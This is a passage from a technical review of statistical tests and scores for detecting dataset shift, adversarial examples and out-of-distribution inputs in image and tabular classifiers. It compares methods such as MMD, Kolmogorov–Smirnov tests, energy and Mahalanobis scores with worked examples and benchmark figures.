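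Some of the successes were easier than they look. On MNIST, an ε of 0.275 is about 70 brightness steps in an 8-bit image, whereas Zhou and colleagues use one to eight. On DREBIN, FGSM and the support vector machine attack produce fractional values for features that can only be 0 or 1. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks are easy to detect. A rule that rejected any fractional value would catch each adversarial example individually, without a statistical test.

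The same measurements show that the MMD can be larger for a harmless change than for an attack. The MMD between mirrored digits and the clean set was 0.306, compared with 0.281 for FGSM images with ε = 0.07.

Grosse and colleagues then ran a separate test for each class, which reduced the number of examples needed in several cases. On DREBIN, detecting FGSM took ten examples instead of 50. These counts are per class, so a ten-class problem could need ten times as many inputs in total if the attack is spread evenly across classes. The paper is inconsistent about MNIST. Grouping images by their original class gives better results in the table, but the text says that grouping them by predicted class works better. The difference matters because a defender knows only the predicted class.

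They also tried the kernel test with a query batch of one, along with other simple outlier detectors, and found that many of these could not handle high-dimensional data reliably. They therefore added the extra output class for adversarial examples.

### A stronger attack

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner repeated the kernel test with their own attack, C&W, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They first checked that clean images passed, then made adversarial examples as an attacker unaware of the detector would.

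The test did not detect the attack on MNIST with 100 adversarial images, or on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000, one for every image in the standard test set. The attack used smaller perturbations than FGSM but was not designed to evade detection.

Other results give an estimate of how much smaller the changes are. FGSM with ε = 0.275 can move an MNIST image by a straight-line distance of up to 0.275 × √784, or 7.7. Elsewhere in the same paper, Carlini and Wagner report that their attack moved images by an average distance of 2.05 on an undefended MNIST network and 0.169 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, 0.169 is a typical change of 0.003 per value, which is less than one brightness step.

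The MNIST result is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result. According to Gretton and colleagues' analysis, the smallest MMD that the test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. If the MMD is roughly proportional to the size of the perturbation, a perturbation 3.8 times smaller requires about 14 times as many images, or 700 instead of 50. This crude estimate suggests that 100 images were too few and that a larger batch might have worked. Batch size is a less plausible explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, because that test failed with 10,000 images.

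### Why pixel distances miss small changes

The direction of the perturbations matters as well as their size. Suppose two unrelated colour photographs, each with 3,072 values, typically differ by 0.3 in each value. The distance between them is 0.3 × √3,072, or 16.6, and the median rule sets σ to about that distance. An attack with ε = 8/255 moves each photograph by up to 1.7.

The squared MMD is about 0.007 if the attack adds the same pattern to every photograph, but about 0.00002, several hundred times smaller, if it adds an unrelated pattern to each one. Unrelated patterns increase the squared distance between a clean and an attacked photograph by 3, and between two attacked photographs by 6. The squared MMD adds the average similarity among attacked photographs once and subtracts the average similarity between clean and attacked photographs twice, so the two effects almost cancel.

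Real adversarial patterns fall between these cases, since they depend on both the image and the classifier. A Gaussian kernel on pixels mainly measures how different the photographs are overall, which has little to do with whether a network will misclassify them.

### What the re-test leaves open

Carlini and Wagner argued that, since MMD is one of the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data, statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification". Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the test with this kernel, applied to pixels, did not detect their attack.

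*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* repeated the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and also found that it failed. Optimising the kernel's bandwidth for test power gave much better results on raw pixels against the two attacks compared, FGSM and Square, which uses a network's scores but not its gradients. The default bandwidth was therefore part of the problem. Learned kernels on a network's internal features later improved detection further.

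Carlini and Wagner's own results are also evidence that the images differ measurably from clean ones. They retrained the detector with the extra output class on examples from the C&W attack. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of new examples individually, provided the attacker did not know about the detector. A batch of 100 such images is therefore easy to distinguish from a clean batch with the right statistic.

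On CIFAR-10, the detector had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones, which makes it useless for judging single images. But if errors on different images are independent, it would flag about 40 of 100 clean images, give or take five, and about 70 of 100 adversarial images. Counting flags would then almost always distinguish the two batches, whereas the kernel test failed with 10,000 images.

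This comparison favours the retrained network, which had learned from examples of the attack, while the kernel test used only clean reference data. The network's advantage also depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained MNIST network directly, they succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% larger on average.

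## Detecting dataset shift from a classifier's outputs

Black-box shift detection compares the deployed classifier's outputs on reference inputs with its outputs on new ones. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's retrained networks, it needs no attack examples and no new training. Lipton and colleagues proposed it for label shift, and Rabanser and colleagues later tested it on many other shifts, including adversarial examples.

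### From softmax outputs to an alarm

For a classifier with K classes, the usual version of the test has four steps:

1. Run the reference set through the classifier and keep the K softmax values for each input. The classifier should not have trained on these inputs, because networks tend to be more confident on their own training data.
2. Do the same with the query batch.
3. For each class, compare the reference values with the query values using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which gives one p-value per class.
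4. Raise the alarm if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K.

The KS statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$Z=\max_z\left|F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{query}}(z)\right|$$

F(z) is the share of values in a set that are at most z. Suppose a model gives four reference X-rays pneumonia probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and gives a query batch of four new X-rays 0.35, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. At z = 0.3, F is 0.75 for the reference set and 0 for the query batch. No gap is larger, so Z is 0.75. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight values into two sets of four, 16 give a Z of at least 0.75, so the p-value is 16/70, or about 0.23.

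For larger sets, a formula replaces the counting. With n reference inputs and m query inputs, a test at level a rejects the null hypothesis when Z exceeds about

$$\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{a}{2}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

With 10,000 reference inputs, 100 query inputs and a level of 0.05, the gap must exceed 0.14.

Step 4 is the Bonferroni correction. Ten independent tests at 0.05 each would raise at least one false alarm on about 40% of clean batches. Dividing α = 0.05 by ten classes gives each test a level of 0.005, which keeps the total false-alarm rate to at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent. A smallest p-value of 0.003 triggers the alarm, but 0.02 doesn't, although it would be low enough in a single test at 0.05.

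For ten classes, the correction raises the required gap only from 0.14 to 0.17. Detecting a gap of 0.14 would then take 1.6 times as many query inputs. Even a separate test on each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would raise the required gap only to about 0.24.

A simpler version uses only the predicted labels. It counts how often the classifier predicts each class in each of the two sets and compares the counts with a chi-squared test, which sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count.

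### Why the outputs reveal label shift

Since label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, a fixed classifier makes the same errors on each class at the same rates as before. If ŷ is the predicted label, its new distribution is

$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,q(y=j)$$

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 1% of those who don't. The share of patients it flags is then 1% plus 0.79 times the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1% it flags 1.1% of patients, and at 5% it flags 4.95%. Any change in prevalence changes the share of patients flagged, even though the model makes mistakes.

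Lipton and colleagues prove the general version under three assumptions. The shift must be a pure label shift, every class in the new data must also occur in the old data, and the classifier's confusion matrix must be invertible. This matrix records how often the classifier predicts each class for inputs of each true class. Under these assumptions, the distribution of predicted labels changes if and only if the distribution of true labels does.

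A model with separate classes for viral and bacterial pneumonia would violate the third assumption if it couldn't distinguish them. If viral cases rose and bacterial cases fell by the same number, its outputs would stay the same. When the matrix is invertible, the equation can also be used to calculate prevalence from the model's outputs. If the model flags 4.95% of a clinic's patients, the clinic can subtract 1% and divide by 0.79 to recover the prevalence of 5%.

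On MNIST, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives from the reference data and used a KS test to compare the outputs of a small two-layer network. With half of the fives removed, the KS test had more power than a kernel test on the images and came close to an ideal test that compared the true labels. When there was no shift, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be.

Power rose as the network trained for longer. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) found that the test's power fell as they replaced more of a model's predictions with random labels, so a weaker classifier also detects shift less well.

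### Shifts that leave the outputs unchanged

Outside label shift, a change in the distribution of outputs still implies a change in the distribution of inputs, but a change in the inputs no longer guarantees a change in the distribution of outputs.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the model flags 40 of them along with ten healthy people. The hospital buys a new X-ray machine, and the model now flags only ten of the patients with pneumonia, along with 40 healthy people. It still flags 50 patients, so a test on predicted labels doesn't detect the change, although the share of flags that are correct has fallen from 80% to 20%. A test on softmax values might detect it if the model gives its predictions lower probabilities on the new images. No test on the classifier's outputs can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

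Comparing a network's internal features reduces this risk. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs a KS test on a sliding window of classifier scores and an MMD test on the network's representations of the same inputs, and notes that MMD can respond to shifts that leave the distribution of scores unchanged. But it is sometimes useful to ignore a shift. If a new machine adds a grey border that the classifier ignores, a test on outputs will avoid the alarm that a test on pixels would raise.

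Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct shifts that any such reduction of the data will hide, but they speculate that such shifts are very rare when nobody is trying to evade the test.

### Other ways to reduce the inputs

The classifier's outputs are one way to summarise an image in a few numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead uses the weighted sums of pixels that capture the most variation between images. Sparse random projection uses weighted sums with random weights, many of them zero. An autoencoder is a network for compressing an image and reconstructing it from the compressed version, which can serve as the summary. An untrained autoencoder also works, acting as a random non-linear projection.

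After any of these reductions, the detector can run a KS test on each number, with a Bonferroni correction, or a single MMD test on all of them. The KS test also works on a single score per input. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) applies it to an OOD score that measures how much closer an input's features are to one class than to the training data as a whole.

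The classifier two-sample test takes a different approach:

1. Label the reference inputs "old" and the query inputs "new", and split each set in half.
2. Train a classifier on the first halves to tell old from new.
3. Measure its accuracy on the second halves.
4. Use a binomial test to check whether the accuracy differs from 50%, the rate that guessing would give.

With 50 old and 50 new inputs held out, the classifier must label at least 61 of the 100 correctly for a p-value below 0.05. An accuracy of 61% also suggests that, apart from sampling error, the probability of some event differs between the two distributions by at least 2 × (0.61 − 0.5), or 0.22. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses this relation with a nearest-neighbour classifier and gets the p-value by shuffling labels.

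The test works poorly on small batches because it uses half the data for training. With ten query images and ten reference images, the classifier trains on five of each and must then classify nine of the other ten correctly for the test to detect a shift. The classifier also needs retraining for every new batch.

### The comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used clean validation images as the reference set and altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images. They drew query batches of 10 to 10,000 test images, or up to 1,000 for the slower MMD test. Every statistical test used α = 0.05, and they repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. The label classifier and the old-versus-new classifier were both ResNet-18 networks, and PCA, random projection and the autoencoders each reduced an image to 32 numbers.

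This table gives the percentage of shifts that each method detected, averaged over all the types of shift.

| Test | What it compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | Softmax outputs | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| KS | Trained autoencoder | 18 | 38 | 55 | 69 |
| KS | Untrained autoencoder | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| KS | PCA | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| KS | Random projection | 15 | 27 | 55 | 68 |
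| KS | Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Chi-squared | Predicted labels | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Binomial | Old-versus-new classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| MMD | Untrained autoencoder | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| MMD | Softmax outputs | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| MMD | Raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |

The KS test on softmax outputs did best overall. Its lead was clearest at 1,000 images, where it detected 70% of shifts and the next best method detected 61%. The chi-squared test on predicted labels did much worse, so the classifier's confidence contains information about shift that its predicted labels don't.

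It is more surprising that softmax outputs did badly with MMD. A likely reason is that most softmax values are very close to 0 or 1. If a shift raises the typical value for a wrong class from 0.0001 to 0.001, the KS test can detect the change easily, because the test depends only on the order of the values. But a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth treats the two values as practically identical.

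Detection rates differ greatly between shifts, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the rate for each shift, using the KS test on softmax outputs. Each rate comes from 30 tests (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so one more detection changes it by about three percentage points.

| Shift | Alteration | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
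| Medium noise | Standard deviation 10 | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Large noise | Standard deviation 100 | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Small image change | Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Medium image change | The same, stronger | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Large image change | Rotation by up to 90° | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| Knock-out | Removing images of one class | 7 | 40 | 70 |
| Knock-out and medium image change | Both, with half the images changed | 93 | 100 | 100 |
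| One class only | A single class, with medium image change | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Knock-out is pure label shift, the case that the theory covers, yet the test needed thousands of images to detect it reliably. Each of the ten classes makes up 10% of the images. With a nearly perfect classifier, removing all of one class creates a gap of 0.10 between the reference and query distributions of that class's softmax value. Removing half of the class creates a gap of 0.047, and removing a tenth creates a gap of 0.009. Against 10,000 reference images, the KS test can detect a gap of about 0.057 with 1,000 query images and 0.024 with 10,000. It should therefore usually detect only complete removal with 1,000 images, and both complete and half removal with 10,000. These are one-third and two-thirds of the cases, close to the measured detection rates of 40% and 70%.

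The number of images needed when only part of a batch is altered also follows the inverse-square rule fairly well. The KS test on softmax outputs detected 61% of shifts with 50 images when all of them were altered, and needed 200 images to detect 60% when half were altered. When the altered share fell from half to a tenth, keeping the detection rate just above 50% took about 20 times as many images, compared with the 25 times predicted by the rule.

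### Adversarial examples as one more shift

Rabanser and colleagues handled FGSM images like any other dataset shift. Averaged over both datasets and all three fractions of adversarial images, the KS test on softmax outputs detected 13% of the shifts with ten images, 43% with 100, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000. The best MMD test overall, which used an untrained autoencoder, detected 27% with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

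They count FGSM among the easily detectable shifts, but this is weak evidence that the test protects a classifier. They don't report the size of the perturbation, which makes their detection rates hard to compare with those of other detectors. FGSM is also a crude attack, and the study includes neither PGD nor C&W. An attack also doesn't have to change the distribution of outputs. If an attacker turns some cats into dogs and equally many dogs into cats, with the usual confidence in each case, a test on softmax outputs won't detect the attack.

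### Finding typical shifted inputs and judging harm

An operator learns little from an alarm about what has changed. The classifier trained to tell old data from new can help identify the change, because it gives every input a probability of being new. Rabanser and colleagues show the operator the inputs with the highest probabilities as typical examples of the shift.

The tests unexpectedly detected a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from one distribution. Many of the most typical shifted images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A separate KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The shift was real but did not noticeably harm the classifier.

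To judge whether a shift is harmful, the operator obtains correct labels for the most typical shifted inputs and checks the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. Rabanser and colleagues applied this to COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from many angles. They used angles from 0° to 175° as the old data and 180° to 355° as the new. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

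They report that this takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than the sample has inputs. But accuracy on the most unusual inputs can differ from accuracy on the whole stream. If a tenth of the images are rotated, and the model gets 60% of those and 95% of the rest right, its overall accuracy is 91.5%, but the check would give a figure close to 60%. The check also assumes that someone can supply the correct labels. That is a strong assumption for a deployed system, and later methods try to estimate the harm without labels.

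The size of the test statistic may help distinguish attacks from natural shift. Zhou and colleagues compared two of USAD's statistics on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of natural images made to resemble CIFAR-10, and on PGD images with ε = 4/255. With batches of 50, both statistics raised alarms on fewer than 10% of the natural batches and on all of the PGD batches. With a stricter threshold that allowed alarms on only 1% of the natural batches, both still detected over 99.5% of the PGD batches. The operator needs examples of acceptable change to set such a threshold, and a larger natural shift could still exceed it.

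### Smaller windows at lower cost

The KS test compares every new window with the whole reference set. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) reduces the reference set to ten pairs of numbers in advance.

Their detector gives each input one confidence score, which is high when the softmax output favours a single class. It uses clean data to set ten thresholds, so that about 90% of inputs exceed the first, about 80% exceed the second, and so on. It also computes a lower bound on each of these shares that should hold for clean data with high probability. At run time, it measures the share of the window above each threshold and how far that share falls below the bound. If the bound is 40% but only 25% of the window exceeds the threshold, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The detector averages the ten shortfalls and uses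 a t-test to decide whether the average is above zero.

With a simulated reference set of one million inputs and a window of ten, the window-based detector took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the KS test on softmax outputs. A KS detector could avoid much of that difference by sorting the reference values once and then only looking up where the new values fall among them. In a 1,000-class problem, it would still have to store 1,000 softmax values for each reference image, while the window-based detector stores 20 numbers in total.

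Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, natural images chosen to be difficult, and attacks. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the shifts, for telling shifted windows from clean ones with a ResNet-50 classifier. The last row applies a t-test to per-input confidence scores.

| Detector | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
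|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-based detector | 78 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| KS on softmax outputs | 61 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| t-test on per-input confidence | 64 | 74 | 80 | 90 |

The advantage was largest for small windows, perhaps because the KS method takes the smallest of 1,000 noisy p-values. But it didn't hold for every shift. On ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the classifier's classes, MMD on penultimate features reached an AUC of 96% with ten images, compared with 61% for the window-based detector.

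For FGSM at ε = 0.0001, the window-based detector reached 71% with ten images, 88% with 50 and 99% with 200. The KS test on softmax outputs reached 32%, 64% and 80% for the same batch sizes. The 32% is worse than guessing, which suggests that results from 15 random splits are noisy. The attack was very weak, reducing accuracy only from 80.4% to 75.2%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation is about a fortieth of an 8-bit brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase it.

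The detector also can't detect a shift that makes the classifier more confident, as some attacks do, because it counts only shortfalls in confidence. The t-test treats the ten results from each input as independent observations, although they depend on each other, so the false-alarm rate may exceed α. The AUC would not reveal this problem because it does not depend on the chosen threshold.

### Combining detectors

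Different tests detect different shifts, so an operator may want to run several. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt combined the KS test on a model's outputs with KS tests on its input features, using a Bonferroni correction for the pair. They tried this with random forests (collections of decision trees) on 21 tabular datasets.

They also replaced the usual significance level with one fitted to each dataset. A two-class model's two softmax values always add up to 1, so the two KS tests give the same result and the Bonferroni correction halves α unnecessarily. To avoid this, they ran the detector on 100 random splits of clean data and set the level at the 5th percentile of the p-values. For two-class datasets, this level averaged 0.089 instead of 0.025. Because it depends on only about five of the 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate for one dataset could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

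The table gives the percentage of shifts detected with 1,000 inputs. The two attacks work by querying the model and don't need its gradients.

| Shift | Outputs | Features | Both, with fitted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing part of the largest class | 23 | 11 | 34 |
| Small Gaussian noise | 74 | 96 | 99 |
| Under-sampling (dropping inputs by their features) | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| ZOO attack | 21 | 43 | 45 |
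| Boundary attack | 72 | 77 | 98 |

The combination did at least as well as either test alone on all five, but some of its gain comes from the fitted level, which the single tests in the table lack. Testing the features usually worked better than testing the outputs, the reverse of the result on images. A single column of tabular data, such as a customer's age, often means something by itself, whereas a single pixel rarely does, so the advantage of softmax outputs may be specific to images and similar data.

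### Comparisons from 2026

Feature tests also have problems on large tables. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial shifts into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The KS test with a Bonferroni correction raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was a shift. Some columns behaved like identifiers, so their values differed between the old and new samples regardless of any real change, and one such column is enough to trigger an alarm with this method.

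An approximate version of MMD worked better. It turns each row into 200 random features and compares their averages, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. It detected 80.4% of strong shifts, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. It could not reliably distinguish shifted data from clean data when the shift altered fewer than 0.6% of the values in the target column.

Pullu and colleagues also repeated part of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparison. Their detection rates for KS on pixels, KS on random projections and MMD differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the test on softmax outputs, so their results support the general reliability of the original study but are not evidence for its main finding.

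In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared batch tests with per-input OOD detectors on aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on two others that shared some of its classes. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of these. Tests on penultimate features in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift better with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, whereas the KS test uses only the largest gap. It was already reliable with 16 images.

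Six per-input detectors did much worse on the same shift, with AUCs between 71% and 77%. When set to catch 95% of the inputs they were meant to detect, they had false-positive rates of 83% to 88%. Most took less than a millisecond per image.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The batch tests' rate is the share of shifted windows they flagged, which does not account for false alarms on clean windows. Pooling also explains much of the gap. Under the normal model used earlier for averaged scores, averaging a per-input score with an AUC of 72% over 16 images would detect about 96% of shifted windows at a 5% false-alarm rate. Real scores gain less from averaging than that model predicts, but a per-input detector that looks weak on single images could still be useful on a window.

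## Out-of-distribution detectors that screen single inputs

An OOD detector that judges one input at a time works as a gate. It computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the input passes, the classifier's label stands. Otherwise the gate refers the input to something slower, such as a human expert. For a score S(x) that is high for ordinary inputs and a threshold λ, the rule is

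$$\text{decision}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{accept}&\text{if }S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{refer}&\text{if }S(x)<\lambda\end{cases}$$

Nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like, so the operator usually sets the threshold λ from clean data alone, often so that the detector accepts 95% of clean inputs.

Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier. They don't require retraining, so they don't change the classifier's accuracy.

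### Scores from a trained classifier

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made the standard baseline. Networks can give OOD inputs scores as high as those they give their other mistakes, but OOD inputs tend to score somewhat lower than clean ones, so the score is still useful for ranking.

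Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (13, 3, 3) both give a maximum probability of 0.9999, although the second set is larger throughout. The energy score, proposed by Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that information:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Low energy indicates an ordinary input, so the gate uses the score S(x) = −E(x). Logits of (10, 0, 0) have an energy of about −10.0, and logits of (13, 3, 3) have about −13.0. Logits of (2, 1, 1), which are typical of a low-confidence prediction, have −2.55.

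The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Clean inputs tend to have lower energy but a larger top logit, so these differences partly cancel. For the logits (10, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), the energies differ by 7.45, but the log probabilities are almost 0 and −0.55, a gap of only 0.55. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number from another dataset, SVHN, maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

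Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of the training data. For an input with correct class y, the loss is −z_y − E(x). Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the loss, so the argument is not a proof, and the support for the score is mostly experimental.

The Mahalanobis score looks at penultimate features instead of logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it for both of the problems in their title. From the training data, the detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is

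$$M(x)=\max_c\;-(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

where f(x) is the feature vector of the input. This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the ordinary variation in each direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 away from the mean in the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while an input 2 away in the second has 4/0.25 = 16.

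The score suits features that form a bell-shaped cloud around each class mean, with the same shape for every class. Such clouds lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might form them. Softmax probabilities don't guarantee this, since other distributions can produce them too. But Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean by this distance was about as accurate as using the softmax output, which is some evidence that the features fit this pattern well.

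*ReAct* (2021) caps the penultimate-layer features before another detector computes its score. It replaces each feature h with min(h, c), where c is a cap such as the 90th percentile of the features of clean data. The idea is that OOD inputs often produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits. Suppose a logit is the sum of three features. A clean input with features 1.5, 1.8 and 1.2 gets 4.5, and an OOD input with 0.2, 0.3 and 6.0 gets 6.5. With a cap of 2, the clean input still gets 4.5, but the OOD input drops to 2.5.

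### AUROC and the false-positive rate

AUROC is another name for the AUC, and here it measures how well a detector separates OOD inputs from clean ones. It summarises performance across all thresholds, whereas a deployed gate uses only one.

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the single threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Most OOD research treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the gate accepts when it accepts 95% of clean inputs. Some studies treat OOD inputs as positive instead, so FPR95 is the share of clean inputs that the gate refers when it detects 95% of OOD inputs. A lower FPR95 is better under both definitions.

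A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many OOD inputs. If clean and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 90% corresponds to an FPR95 of 43%. Reducing the FPR95 to 5% requires an AUROC of 99%.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank two detectors differently. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six OOD datasets and found that using energy instead of the maximum softmax probability reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, the FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, while the AUROC got slightly worse.

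Lee and colleagues' results show that additions to a score can greatly improve detection. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32.5% of SVHN images and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 96.4%. One moves the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, and the other combines scores from several layers, with weights learned from validation examples. Their detector also caught 95.8% of C&W adversarial examples, compared with 82.9% for LID, but an attacker who knows about the detector can target its score as well.

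### When OOD inputs are rare

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, which AUROC and FPR95 do not reflect. If 100 inputs in a million are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only 0.94% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

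$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The usual benchmark threshold, which flags 5% of clean inputs, would do worse. Even with a 95% detection rate, only about one alarm in 527 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could flag only about one clean input in 10,500. That would require an AUROC of about 99.99% if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread.

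Even so, a flagged input is 94 times as likely to be OOD as a random one, and the operator has to check about 10,000 inputs instead of a million. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a check takes and how much harm a miss does. But almost all the inputs staff check will be false alarms, and the operator can't use a benchmark score to predict how many there will be.

### Near and far test sets

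OpenOOD, the standard benchmark suite, divides its test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes in meaning or appearance, and far-OOD inputs differ from them more, as Genç explains in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets include CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of other kinds of objects, and the far sets include MNIST's handwritten digits.

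The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses CLIP, a network that compares images with text, did much worse on near sets than on far ones. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data, its AUROC was 100% on MNIST but 91.8% on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the clean data, its AUROC was 96.7% on Textures, a far set, and 84.2% on NINCO, a near set of carefully checked photographs. Its FPR95 was 18.2% on Textures and 60.9% on NINCO.

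Part of this gap on ImageNet comes from how OpenOOD defines near and far sets. Because ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much, OpenOOD splits the sets by how hard they are to detect rather than strictly by meaning, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

The tuning procedure can also make detectors look better than they would in practice. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tunes detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images as examples of OOD inputs, and Tiny ImageNet is also one of the near test sets. The tuning and test images are different, but an operator rarely has a sample from the same source as the OOD inputs the detector will face.

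In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. They took validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept the 655 for which their annotators agreed on a specific label outside those classes. One image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but ImageNet labels it as an electric ray.

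The table gives their results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight ImageNet classifiers they tried. For each test set and measure, it shows the best result from 21 detectors.

| Test set | OpenOOD group | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8 | 98.8 |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| Textures | Far | 21.2 | 94.1 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1 | 92.7 |
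| Fi-ImageNet-1k | – | 65.0 | 84.2 |

Textures is harder than NINCO here, although it belongs to the far group. This may be because some of the older sets contain images that belong to an ImageNet class, and a detector that correctly accepts them is counted as wrong. The figures are also optimistic in one respect, since an operator can't choose the best detector for OOD inputs that haven't arrived yet.

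Fi-ImageNet-1k is an extreme case because people had already mistaken every image in it for one of the classes. Larger networks helped only a little. The best FPR95 was 80.2% for a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters, and 64.4% for DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion.

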